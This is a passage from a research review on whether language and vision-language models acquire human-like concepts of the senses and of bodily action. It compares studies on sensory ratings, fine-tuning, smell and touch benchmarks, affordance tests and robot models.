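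Model size also mattered much more than image training when models had to answer questions about the senses. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. The instruction-tuned text-only Qwen2 with 72 billion parameters answered 62.3% correctly, and its vision-language version 63.9%. The 7-billion-parameter vision-language version scored 51.0%. Making that model ten times larger added about 13 percentage points, while adding image training to the large text-only model added less than 2. Across four matched pairs of models, image training added an average of 2.3 points.

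These results favour scale, but larger models are also better at multiple-choice tests and rating scales in general. The negative sensory scores in the table are especially suspicious. They mean the smallest Llama and Gemma models tended to give higher sensory ratings to words that people rated lower. A model that simply lacked sensory knowledge would score near zero, so these models probably misread the questions or used the scale in an odd way.

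### Tuning a model on human ratings

If a model has the relevant information but can't turn it into ratings, a modest amount of fine-tuning should help. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* Before fine-tuning, its ratings for sight correlated at −0.08 with people's, even though OpenAI had trained it on images.

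Wu, Conde and colleagues tuned one copy on people's Lancaster ratings of 2,358 English words, with one question and answer for each word and dimension (25,938 in all). They tuned a second copy on Dutch ratings of the same concepts, but only for the six senses, and a third on 800 of the multiple-choice questions from Yang and colleagues. They then had every copy rate 1,572 English words that had not been in the rating examples, and used representational similarity analysis to compare the results with the human ratings.

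| Version of GPT-4o-mini | All dimensions | Motor dimensions only |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.192 | 0.105 |
| Tuned on English ratings | 0.724 | not given |
| Tuned on Dutch sensory ratings | 0.577 | 0.345 |
| Tuned on multiple-choice questions | higher than before tuning | 0.140 |

Tuning on English ratings brought the correlation with human ratings above 0.8 on seven of the eleven dimensions. The correlation for touch rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56, probably because people rate most words close to zero for taste, which leaves little variation to learn from.

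The model can't have learned the taste or feel of 1,572 new things from ratings of other words. Some of the new words must have resembled words in the examples, but the model still had to use what it already represented about them. The Dutch ratings support this, since the model could apply them to English words and, to some extent, to actions the Dutch examples never covered.

How accurately the model rated a word before tuning also had almost no relation to how accurately it rated that word afterwards (a correlation of −0.05), so tuning did more than shift every rating in the same direction. Wu, Conde and colleagues describe this as a reorganisation of the model's concept space. But they measured that space from the model's ratings, not its activations, so the model may have only learned a better way to convert existing information into numbers. The weak effect of the multiple-choice practice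 fits that explanation, because the third copy had practised on hundreds of questions about the senses, yet its ratings on five dimensions were no better than before.

Wu, Conde and colleagues suggest that tuning on a limited number of ratings could avoid the expense of training on images. Their experiment can't establish that, because GPT-4o-mini had already been trained on images. They would need to repeat it with a text-only model, ideally one from a matched pair.

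### Rating a property and using it

A person who can rate "justice" for its emotional content might never think of emotion when asked what justice brings to mind. To test models for this difference, Chlapanis and colleagues used them to repeat an experiment in which people had listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the responses into four categories, shown here with example responses to "sympathy": sensory or motor experience ("hug"), social situations ("friends"), internal states ("joy") and verbal associations ("sun"). For each category, they correlated its share of people's responses to each noun with its share of a model's responses.

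The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, had an average correlation of 0.375 with people, far below the estimated human ceiling of 0.97. About a third of people's responses concerned emotions or other internal states, compared with 8% to 14% for three leading models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Almost half of those models' responses were verbal associations, compared with about a quarter of people's.

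The original participants answered in German and the models in English, which could have widened the gap. But a second experiment, in which people and models gave clues to English words, had a similar result. The best correlation for abstract words was 0.37, with a ceiling of 0.92. The models did better on concrete words, so Chlapanis and colleagues argue that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. Yet the best correlation for concrete words was only 0.53, with almost the same ceiling, so the models' responses to those words also differed considerably from people's.

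The gap between explicit rating and listing remained when the comparison was limited to the 93 nouns and three categories that the rating task and the first listing task shared. The models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating but only 32% when listing.

A model may also list different things because its developers trained it to be a helpful assistant. When asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0.27 to 0.34. Instruction tuning seems to have a larger effect. Under the same prompt, the untuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.45 and the tuned version 0.36. The 77-model study found the opposite for similarity judgements, where tuning was the factor that most clearly helped. However, the untuned models needed three examples to do the listing task, and those examples may have influenced their responses.

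Neither image training nor size reliably helped models with listing properties. Both Qwen3-VL models scored lower than their text-only counterparts, by 0.02 at 4 billion parameters and 0.10 at 8 billion. The largest Gemma 3 scored 0.20 and the smallest 0.27, although the larger Llama and Qwen3 models did better than the smaller ones. Scale improved sensory ratings, but that evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use the same properties unprompted.

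To find out whether models represent these properties internally, Chlapanis and colleagues examined two Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into a sum of simpler patterns:

activations ≈ baseline + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. There are thousands of features, but training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any given input. As with SPoSE's dimensions, researchers can try to name a feature by looking at what activates it.

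Chlapanis and colleagues began with 425 nouns that were strongly sensory or motor, emotional, social or abstract. They had another model write ten riddle-like sentences ending in each noun, removed the noun, and recorded which features were active just before Gemma would have produced the missing word. They kept the features that responded to at least five nouns from one category. Then they asked Gemma to list properties of the 751 nouns from the rating task and compared the strength of each feature with people's ratings of those nouns.

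For most properties, the best feature had a correlation with human ratings between 0.6 and 0.8. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the best features. But correlations this high across 751 nouns are very unlikely to occur by chance. Even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, whose sensory ratings had scored below zero, had features that followed people's sensory ratings.

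It is less clear what the features represent. One sensory feature responded mainly to edible things, so it could follow taste ratings just by separating food from everything else. A feature associated with movement responded mostly to forceful or momentous events. When the researchers artificially strengthened features, the share of responses in the intended category rose by about 15 percentage points for a social feature and 5 for a sensory one. They treat this only as a check that the features affect the output, since forcing a feature to be active doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

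Still, the features make it harder to interpret the gains from scale. If the smallest Gemma already had information about how people experience words but couldn't express it in ratings, some of the larger model's advantage must come from answering the questions better. The smallest Qwen models showed a similar gap between activations and answers in Linhardt and colleagues' similarity test. Comparing the sensory features of small and large models would help show how much of the gain is in the concepts themselves.

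## Hearing, touch, taste and smell

Captioned photographs contain no sounds, textures, flavours or smells. A vision-language model might still learn something about them from how things look, since a glossy fabric, for example, is usually smooth. It might also learn from text, since people write about music, clothes and food. A few researchers use recordings from touch sensors and electronic noses instead. Xu and colleagues' ratings gave mixed evidence about image training, with GPT-4 close to people on taste and Gemini far from them. Those ratings were of words, whereas the studies below mostly compare models with people who heard, tasted, touched or smelled something.

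### Six kinds of sensory judgement

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-4 and its text-only predecessors, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, to rate the similarity of pairs of tones, colours, speech sounds, flavours and instruments from 0 to 1. The prompts contained only text, so the researchers represented each stimulus by a number, a symbol or a name. Each prompt described what people had judged, gave three example pairs with human ratings, and ended with the pair to be rated. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair and correlated the averages with the human data.

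The table shows the correlation they highlight for each domain, and how far GPT-4 exceeded the average of the two older models.

| Domain | Stimuli | Description in the prompt | Correlation with people | GPT-4's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | frequency in hertz | 0.92 (GPT-4) | 0.16 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | decibels | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) | none |
| Colour | 14 colours | hex code | 0.89 (GPT-4) | 0.15 |
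| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | phonetic symbol | 0.57 (GPT-4) | 0.14 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | name | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) | 0.16 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | name | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) | none |

The three highest correlations are in domains where the prompt gave a measurement or something close to one. The loudness result is the least impressive, because a model can compare 72 decibels with 74 by subtraction.

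Pitch requires more than that. Doubling a tone's frequency raises it by an octave, and Western listeners hear notes an octave apart as especially alike. The number of a note on the semitone scale is

p = 12 × log₂(f / 440) + 69

where f is its frequency in hertz. A tone of 440 hertz is therefore note 69 and one of 880 hertz is note 81, twelve semitones higher. The models' ratings generally fell as notes got further apart but jumped at exactly twelve semitones, as people's did. When the researchers smoothed GPT-3's ratings and arranged the notes in three dimensions, they formed a spiral with one octave per turn, a shape long familiar from research on human listeners. GPT-3 had no training on sound or images, so it must have got this structure from text. Books on music theory explain octaves at length, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves and harmonic ratios when asked to explain its ratings.

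GPT-4's colour ratings also produced the colour wheel, and its consonants grouped by where in the mouth and throat a speaker forms them. Its correlation with human ratings was only 0.57 for consonants, but the ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at just 0.46, compared with 0.90 for pitch. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as the human data allow in both domains. The pitch and consonant ratings were new, so the models can't have memorised them. The paper gives no comparable figure for human agreement on timbre, so it is hard to know how poor the correlation of 0.42 is.

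Xu and colleagues' reasoning implies that image training should have helped GPT-4 most with colour, but its gain there was about the same as for pitch, taste and consonants. Marjieh and colleagues attribute all of these gains to better training on text. That is plausible, but the colours were presented as hex codes, which gave the model little opportunity to use anything it had learned from pictures, and the models also differ in other ways.

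Training on sound doesn't guarantee a better result either. *Sniff AI* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of how well models capture nuances in expressive piano performances. General-purpose text models did better than CLAP, which was trained on sound recordings paired with text. The comparison did not test image training.

### Taste

The taste data in the six-domain study came from an experiment that recorded how often people mistook one flavour for another. The flavours included salt, sugar, acid, quinine (which is bitter), an artificial sweetener and mixtures such as salt with sugar. Marjieh and colleagues converted the mistakes into similarities with the formula

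similarity of x and y = √[(pₓᵧ × pᵧₓ) / (pₓₓ × pᵧᵧ)]

where pₓᵧ is how often people given x called it y, and pₓₓ is how often they identified x correctly. Suppose people call salt "salt substitute" 30% of the time, make the opposite mistake 20% of the time, and identify each correctly 60% of the time. The similarity is then √(0.06 / 0.36), or 0.41.

GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.54 means that its ratings partly predicted which flavours people confuse. This is a better test of taste than asking whether lemons are sour, but ten flavours provide only 45 pairs. GPT-4's apparent gain over the average is also misleading if 0.54 was the highest score, as it seems to have been. In that case, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5, and beat the average only because GPT-3 did badly.

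Language models also reproduce associations between taste and the other senses. Noema's *Why AI Needs A Sense Of Smell* describes a model that linked sweetness with pink and round things and sourness with yellow, and attributes this to the model's training text. *What Images Cannot Say* (Tsonis, Wang and Kalogeiton, 2026) cites a wine dataset as evidence that text and images can be aligned with how people perceive taste, but doesn't report how much the images contributed. None of these results shows whether image training makes a model's concepts of flavours more human-like than additional text would.

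### Touch

In Zhong, Gatti and colleagues' *TouchAI* (2024), 40 people played a guessing game with a language model. They felt two fabrics hidden in a black box and described how one, the target, differed from the other, the reference. Given the identity of the reference, the system had five attempts to pick the target from a set of 20 textiles. It compared the model's representation of each textile with its representation of the person's description.

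The system succeeded in 18 of 80 rounds, or 22.5%. Five random guesses among the other 19 fabrics would succeed 23.7% of the time (1 − (18/19)⁵). The system identified silk satin in all four of its rounds, but silk satin was also one of the fabrics it guessed most often. It never identified ten of the fabrics, including denim and corduroy.

The model contained some information about how fabrics feel. After each wrong guess, people rated how similar the guessed fabric felt to the target, which produced ratings for 137 pairs. The ratings correlated at 0.44 with the similarities between the model's representations. Of the 20 fabrics, 15 fell into corresponding broad clusters. But for a given fabric, the three that people found most similar overlapped by only 30% with the model's three, compared with about 16% by chance. The model seems to have learned which fabrics belong together but not much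 about how they differ.

The researchers suspect that too little training text is about textiles. They counted words in two common text collections and found colour words roughly 20 to 45 times as often as words from the fabrics' names. But they didn't count words such as "soft" and "rough", and a model probably learns more about touch from those than from the word "taffeta".

Pictures might help where text is scarce, since a photograph can show a fabric's weave and shine. *Sniff AI*, by Zhong and colleagues, summarises an earlier experiment in which six vision-language models described how textiles would feel. Their descriptions differed from people's in sentiment and word choice. This suggests that seeing a fabric isn't enough for a model to describe its feel as people do, but without a text-only comparison, the experiment can't show whether the pictures helped.

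Touch sensors record some of what photographs miss. In a common type, a camera behind a soft pad films how a surface deforms it. *A Touch, Vision, and Language Dataset for Multimodal Alignment* (2024) pairs 44,000 such recordings with photographs and descriptions, and uses them to train an encoder much as CLIP was trained. According to Zhong and colleagues in *TouchAI*, the system matched touch recordings with the right photograph 79.5% of the time and with the right description 36.7% of the time. For photographs and descriptions, the figure was only 28.4%.

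The last two figures suggest that the sensor captures something about feel that a photograph does not. The touch encoder's lead is more notable because GPT-4V, a vision-language model that couldn't touch anything, wrote all but a tenth of the descriptions, which should have favoured the photographs. But the researchers had trained the touch encoder on this dataset, which may account for its lead.

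Later datasets are larger. *Touch100k* (2024) has more than 100,000 samples, with both short phrases and longer descriptions, according to the survey *Tactile-based Multimodal Fusion in Embodied Intelligence* (2026). The survey also describes ImageNet-T, which relies on vision alone and adds descriptions of material and texture to ordinary images. Matching a recording with its description is a different task from judging which fabrics feel alike, so these datasets can't be compared with the guessing game.

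### Why smell has few shared words

English speakers can call a lemon yellow without mentioning any other object, but they usually describe its smell by naming a source, such as "lemony" or "like furniture polish". Kurfalı, Herman and colleagues note in *Investigating the relation between Semantic Space and Olfactory Perceptions using Language Models* that most languages lack dedicated words for smells and that descriptions are often ambiguous. People can tell a great many smells apart, but they are much worse at naming or describing them, as *Predicting natural language descriptions of mono-molecular odorants* explains. Decades of research have not produced a standard set of basic smell words.

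A model trained on text therefore learns about smells mostly through their sources, which could mislead it when unrelated things smell alike.

*Sniff AI* tested this with a game like the one for fabrics. Forty people smelled essential oils and extracts and described them without naming them, and an OpenAI text model tried to pick the right one of 20. With three guesses, it succeeded in 27.5% of rounds, when random guessing would manage about 15%. In a second version, people described how the target differed from a reference scent. The system added the representation of that description to the representation of the reference:

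query = (reference + description) / length of (reference + description)

It then guessed the scent whose representation was closest in direction to the query. With five guesses, it succeeded in 37.5% of rounds. The fabric game had the same number of guesses and alternatives, so the chance level should again be about 23.7%. The text model did better with smells than with fabrics, even though there are few words for smells. Perhaps people found it easier to hint at a plant than at a type of weave.

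The system identified lemon in every round of the first version and peppermint in seven of eight rounds of the second, but never identified rosemary in either. When one person described rosemary as a fresh, green plant used in stews or with chicken, the system guessed eucalyptus. Peppermint made up about a fifth of all guesses in the second version, which helps explain its high score. The scents' catalogue descriptions may also have hurt the system's performance, because they included details such as the plant's botanical name but little about its smell.

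### Larger language models and smell

Kurfalı and colleagues' main study, *Representations of smells* (2025), compared three generations of language models, from static word vectors to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on three sets of odour data. Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4o did especially well when people had judged the similarity of words. Learning from text explains that result more easily than it would explain success on smells people had sniffed. GPT-4o and the text-only Llama 3.1 differ in more than image training, so comparing them can't show what images contributed.

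Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026), in *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores*, compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings of odour names with data from people who had sniffed smells. In the 1980s, more than 100 people rated how well each of 146 descriptions fitted a range of smells, and the researchers calculated how different the resulting profiles were. GPT-4o-mini rated the similarity of every pair of 160 odour names, such as "cis-3-hexenol" and "beta-ionone". Its ratings correlated with the human profiles at 0.33, accounting for about a tenth of the variation.

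The match improved with size across Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. The smallest model has no image training, so the step from 1 to 4 billion changes both image training and size. The step from 4 to 12 billion mainly changes size, which is some evidence that scale helps with smell. Part of the improvement may again come from using the rating scale better. The result also depends on how the researchers measured the human differences, as there was no meaningful match when they used ordinary straight-line distance between the profiles.

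The benchmark by Makri and colleagues asks 1,010 questions about smell, such as which of two substances is more pleasant or which foods give off a certain mixture of molecules. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.4%. DeepSeek's text-only reasoning model scored up to 58.5%, close to the 59.7% of Google's image-trained Gemini 2.5 Pro. A score at that level evidently doesn't require image training, though these models, too, differ in more than whether they were trained on images. Letting models reason longer raised scores by at most about two points.

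Every model did better when the questions used a substance's common name than when they gave its molecular structure in SMILES, a notation that writes atoms and bonds as a line of text. The difference averaged about 7 percentage points and was 18.9 for Llama 3.3. Makri and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on associations with names. But how a molecule smells depends heavily on its structure. One form of carvone smells of spearmint, and its mirror image smells of caraway.

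Mixtures were the hardest for the models to judge. The best score for choosing among four degrees of similarity was 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. Models tended to call two mixtures similar if they shared many molecules. When similar-smelling mixtures shared few molecules, accuracy dropped almost to zero.

### Odour maps built from molecules

A molecule-based odour map is made by giving a network a molecule's atoms and bonds instead of words, and using the network's activations as the molecule's position. The map can include a substance nobody has described, whereas a language model needs text about the substance or something related to it.

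*Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?* (2024) examines MoLFormer, a network trained on chemical data with no information about human smell. The similarities between its representations still correlated with people's similarity judgements in two datasets. More specialised systems do better than language models on mixtures. Makri and colleagues cite POMMIX, whose predictions of how similar mixtures smell correlated with human data at 0.78, while the best language models in their test reached about 0.35. The gap is large, though the two figures may come from different mixtures.

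In *Grounding olfactory perception in language*, Mascart, Tran and colleagues (2026) compared two smell maps based on molecules with one made from written descriptions. They looked for combinations of dimensions in one map that correlated with combinations in another, then added up the squared correlations to estimate how many dimensions the maps share. The two molecule-based maps shared about 21. The description-based map shared 13 with one of them and 15 with the other, so language preserves a good part of the same structure. The molecule-based networks had learned to predict the words people use for smells, which makes the overlap less surprising.

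The text model behind that map also needed special training. Given one person's description of a molecule, general text models ranked another person's description of it among the 20 closest only 38% of the time. Tuning on smell descriptions raised this to 64%. The researchers think the general models gave too much weight to parts of the sentences unrelated to smell. As with GPT-4o-mini's sensory ratings, tuning seems to have made existing information easier to use, although here it may also have added new information about smells.

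### Electronic noses with images and text

In *SmellNet*, Feng, Dai and colleagues (2025) used an electronic nose, an array of cheap gas sensors, to record the smells of 50 foods and other natural substances. With help from laboratory data on the substances' chemistry, their network identified the right one 63.3% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. But SmellNet contains no human ratings, so this accuracy doesn't show whether the network's concepts are human-like. A network could tell cashews from peanuts perfectly without matching people's judgments of which nuts smell alike.

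In *New York Smells*, Ozguroglu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether images can help a network interpret such readings. They carried an electronic nose and a camera around the city, recorded 7,000 pairs of smells and photographs, and trained a smell encoder to match each reading with its photograph. This raised one type of network's accuracy at identifying materials by smell alone from 2.3% to 14.0%, but another's only from 11.9% to 12.3%. Both did somewhat better at identifying objects. The answer key for both tasks came from GPT-4o's labels of the photographs, so the test favours a network that learned from the same pictures.

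Tsonis and colleagues used this dataset to compare images and text as training material for a smell encoder. A photograph of a street may not show a nearby food stall whose smell the sensor picks up, so the researchers had a vision-language model describe each scene and suggest what one might smell there. The table shows how often the encoder's five best matches, out of more than 900 candidates, included the correct photograph or description.

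| What the smell readings were matched with | Correct match in the top five |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 12.1% |
| Names of objects | 8.8% |
| Names and surroundings | 10.8% |
| Names, surroundings and likely smells | 12.4% |
| Photographs and full descriptions together | 14.3% |

Full descriptions worked about as well as photographs, and using both worked best. The scores aren't strictly comparable, since finding a photograph is a different task from finding a description. The text also came from a model that had been given the photographs, so the test doesn't compare images with independently written text. Some of the suggested smells may have been wrong. When another model checked the descriptions against a second camera view, it rated nearly all of them plausible, but only 32.2% correctly predicted something hidden from the first camera. The test still shows that photographs are more useful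 for learning about smell when paired with text about what they leave out.

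## Action and bodily use

To throw a ball well, a person has to judge its weight, decide how hard to throw it and let go at the right moment, and each throw gives feedback that improves the next. A photograph doesn't show how much force or effort a throw took, and writers seldom describe this because most readers have thrown things themselves. Lacking experience of action is different from lacking a sense such as smell, because people can smell bread without doing anything but learn how heavy a bucket is by lifting it. Touch sensors record how a surface responds to contact, but not most of what a person could do with the object.

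The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term "affordance" for a use that an object offers a body. Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, point out that a chair affords sitting to people but not to elephants. An adult can also use a chair to fend off a snarling dog, but a small child can't. A model therefore can't learn affordances from the properties of objects alone. Although it has no human body, it also has to represent what one can do.

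### A newspaper as an umbrella

Suppose someone caught in the rain has a folded newspaper and a wet tissue. The newspaper would keep their hair dry for a few minutes and the tissue wouldn't, although neither is an umbrella.

Simple word association might favour the wet tissue over the newspaper as cover from rain, since "wet" often appears near "rain", while "newspaper" appears near "read" and "headline". A modern language model should still choose the newspaper, if only because stories mention people holding newspapers over their heads in the rain. It might also combine separate facts, for example that folding makes paper stiffer and that wet tissue tears easily. To find out whether a model can work out a use for itself, researchers need to test uses that people rarely write about.

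Images would add information about size and shape. A photograph can show that a newspaper is wide enough to cover a head and stays flat when someone holds it by the edge, while a wet tissue droops. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) traces vision models' representations of affordances to two sources: the geometry of objects and how people interact with them.

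By handling a tissue and a newspaper, a person learns how little force tears the tissue and how much tighter to grip the newspaper when the wind catches it. Someone who has only read newspapers indoors has still learned enough about how they bend and tear to judge that a newspaper would work as an umbrella.

### Early tests with unusual uses

Glenberg and Robertson wrote 18 short scenarios in which a character needs to improvise. In one, Mike is freezing in the wind and can't afford a scarf, so he buys something else to cover his face. The researchers used latent semantic analysis, an early way of computing word vectors from the texts in which words appear, to measure how closely each object was associated with its purpose. They also asked students to rate how sensible each version was. The table gives averages for all 18 scenarios, and the ratings come from the students who judged sensibility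 first.

| Type of object | Mike's object | Word similarity | Sensibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but workable | newspaper | 0.06 | 4.3 |
| Unworkable | matchbook | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| Usual | ski mask | 0.25 | 6.1 |

People easily distinguished the newspaper from the matchbook, but Glenberg and Robertson had deliberately chosen objects that the word vectors couldn't separate. The result shows that people use information the vectors lack, but it only weakly supports their broader claim that relations between words can't, in principle, capture the meaning of new situations.

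Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, repeated the experiment with three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ p for a word to which the model gives probability p, so less probable words have higher surprisal. A model that is sensitive to affordances should assign a higher surprisal to "He used his glasses to dry his feet" than to the same sentence with "shirt" in place of "glasses".

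Only GPT-3 showed this difference reliably. It had about 500 times as many parameters as either of the other models and far more training text, so scale probably helped. But its surprisal explained only 13% of the variation in ratings from 123 students, while knowing whether the use was workable explained 34%.

Surprisal is an imperfect measure of this because it also depends on what writers are likely to mention. Jones and colleagues give the example of pressing a skirt with a warm thermos, which would work but hardly anyone would write about. They also cite an earlier study by Johns and Jones that added people's ratings of perceptual properties to word statistics. On the same scenarios, this combination ranked the usual, workable and unworkable objects in the same order as people did. The information missing from the original word vectors may therefore have been about what the objects are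 like, which a model could learn without acting.

### Newer models

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on written problems that call for an unusual use of an everyday object, such as opening a sealed box with a key. The models often picked a plausible object, but performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the part that makes the use possible. Larger models did better only up to a point, and step-by-step reasoning helped little. The answer key came from a database the researchers built with a language model's help, so the scores don't directly measure agreement with people.

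The same group built a version with pictures in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026). Vision-language models could inspect a scene, then individual objects, then close-ups of their parts. Even the best model solved less than 25% of the problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sometimes did worse than Alibaba's open Qwen models. Adding pictures changed the task and gave the models more opportunities to overlook something, so the low scores aren't evidence that image training is unhelpful.

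Two earlier tests also found large gaps. *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Pro, among the best of 17 models, got 18% of its questions exactly right, while people got 81% to 85%. In *PAC Bench* (2025), Llama 4 Scout named at least one correct affordance of an object 41% of the time, but almost no model could name them all. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and neither test compared vision-language models with their text-only counterparts.

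Yang and colleagues did make that comparison, and some of their questions were about the body, such as whether a person's elbows are above or below the hips when their hands are behind their back. They list body questions among the hardest for models. The average gain of 2.3 points from image training covers all their questions, so it doesn't show how much images helped with these. Questions about where an elbow is also don't test whether a model knows what an arm can lift.

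### Describing what one could do in a scene

Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, compared 18 vision-language models with 2,043 people, using 40 photographs that had never been published. Of the 15 tasks, three concerned affordances: listing what one might do in the scene, telling a blind person how to walk through it, and saying where one could sit. The researchers converted each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated

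score = (d − L) / (U − L)

where d is the typical distance between the model's descriptions and people's. L is how far one person's description typically is from the average of other people's for the same photograph, and U is a large distance between descriptions of different photographs. If d is 0.5, L is 0.4 and U is 0.9, the score is 0.2. A score of 0 means that the model is as close to people as they are to one another, and a score of 1 means that it might as well have described another picture.

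When given the same instructions as people, the models scored about 0.18 (higher scores mean answers less like people's) on general knowledge, such as naming objects, and about 0.17 higher on affordances, the actions an object allows. Scores for descriptions of sounds, smells and other sensations were almost as high as those for affordances. Better prompts lowered the sensory scores by as much as 0.27 but made no reliable difference to the affordance scores.

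Affordance scores didn't reliably improve in newer models either. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the gap doesn't shrink with "model scale", but they tested release date, not size, and a newer model can be smaller than an older one. Their estimate is also consistent with a modest improvement.

The gap may not apply equally to all three tasks. In the paper's follow-up with the newest model from each of six families, models given the photographs averaged 0.16 for walking and sitting. That is no worse than the general knowledge score in the main experiment, so older models or the listing task may account for much of the gap. A model can also differ from people without being wrong. If it names every possible seat in a church when most people mention only the nearest chairs, its score will fall even though a person could sit on all of them.

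### Models trained on movement

The most direct test of whether movement matters would compare action concepts in a model trained on video or robot control, an image-text model, and people. The closest existing studies do not include a comparison with people.

Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained a simulated agent to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a simple grid world. The agent learned by imitating a program that could already do the tasks. Its representations of the instructions initially contained no information about their meaning, so they came entirely from learning which actions to take. The researchers compared these representations with those of the same 108 instructions in text-only and image-text models.

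The similarity score for two models is the proportion of an instruction's 15 nearest neighbours that they have in common, averaged over all the instructions. Image training did not determine how closely a model matched the action model. The action model shared 68% to 70% of neighbours with the text-only models Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, and 66% with BLIP, which learned from images and text. It shared only 31% with CLIP, which also learned from images and text, and 35% with the text-only BERT.

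Milano and Nolfi interpret the high figures as evidence that language, vision and action lead to partly shared concepts. But the models may have little more in common than grouping together instructions that share an action phrase or a colour. The 108 instructions combine six action phrases, three objects and six colours, so each instruction shares its action phrase with 17 others. If two models both grouped the instructions by phrase but ordered them at random within each group, they would share 15/17, or 88%, of each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours, but the single nearest one would match only 1/17, or 6%, of the time. Grouping by colour would give the same figures. The nearest neighbour in the action model matched the one in Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and BLIP only 4% to 7% of the time.

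The grid world also leaves out what makes action distinctive, such as weight, grip and the risk of dropping something. "Pick up" is a single command that works the same way for a key and a box.

Developers build many robot models by training a vision-language model to imitate recorded movements. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) compares one such robot model, π0, with PaliGemma, the vision-language model it came from. Stored patterns with a recognisable meaning were about as common in both, so robot training evidently didn't erase what the model had learned from text and images. The comparison doesn't show whether the model's concepts of grasping or pushing became more human-like.

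Robot training may not give models more human-like concepts of action. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) notes that it mostly rewards a model for reproducing movements accurately in physical space, without requiring the model to group them as language does. For example, placing a cup on a table and dropping it there may involve nearly the same path, but people consider them different actions.

### Too little description or too little acting

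Models may match people weakly on action because text and captions contain too little information about it, or because a learner has to act to understand it. The weakness is less certain than it appears, since the models in Xu and colleagues' study matched people's ratings no worse for action than for the senses once the comparison allowed for disagreement between people.

Rosenberg and colleagues found some support for the first explanation in two collections of about 12 million captioned images each. The captions contained many words related to affordances but very rarely addressed a "you" who might act. In WikiHow's how-to guides, sentences with such words addressed a "you" over 90 percentage points more often. The missing "you" can't be the whole explanation, because vision-language models usually start from language models trained on far more than captions, probably including many how-to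 guides.

Experiments that add information to a model give better evidence. Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on examples that linked the parts of objects to their possible uses. In the best case, this more than doubled the score, even though the models never handled any objects. But the training and test problems came from the same database, so some of the gain may reflect practice with that kind of problem. Tuning GPT-4o-mini on Dutch sensory ratings had also improved its ratings of actions.

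The case for acting rests partly on another experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, which replaced the photographs with written descriptions that gave distances and positions, such as an altar 25 metres ahead and up two shallow steps. People who read them gave answers close to those of people who had seen the photographs, with an average score of 0.11. The models scored 0.22. Both had the same text, so people must have added something, plausibly from a lifetime of walking and sitting. But people may also have been better at imagining the layout, which doesn't necessarily depend on having moved through similar places.

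Even if movement matters, a model seems able to learn some affordances from information about motion, without moving anything itself. *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to predict the paths of objects in simulated interactions. Its representations distinguished affordances such as rolling, and training on 3D simulations worked better than training conventional vision models on a similar task with flat images.

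The evidence so far better supports too little description as the explanation, because models have improved with several kinds of added information that didn't require them to act. None of those improvements made a model match people, so acting may still contribute something. Researchers could test this more directly by comparing π0's and PaliGemma's activations for a set of actions with people's similarity judgements. The test would use activations because π0 outputs only movements. It would also need a copy of PaliGemma trained on written descriptions of the robot recordings used to train π0, to separate the effect of learning to act from that of learning more about action.

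## Whether separately trained text and image models arrive at the same space

A photograph of a lemon on a chopping board and a sentence describing it both record the same scene. If a text-only model and an image-only model each learn enough from their own kind of data, both might end up representing the scene itself, and so arrive at much the same concept space. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) call this idea *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's prisoners, who see only the shadows of real things on a cave wall. They argue that models converge as they grow and learn more tasks, because fewer ways of representing the world still work. If they are right, a large enough language model would have some grounding in vision without ever receiving an image, and pairing images with text would mainly reduce the amount of data the model needs.

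The claim that separately trained text and image models converge is the most direct argument that scale can replace image training. But the models could come to resemble each other without their concepts becoming human-like. Any remaining differences between them may also have causes other than the text model's lack of sensory input.

### Why one world might produce one space

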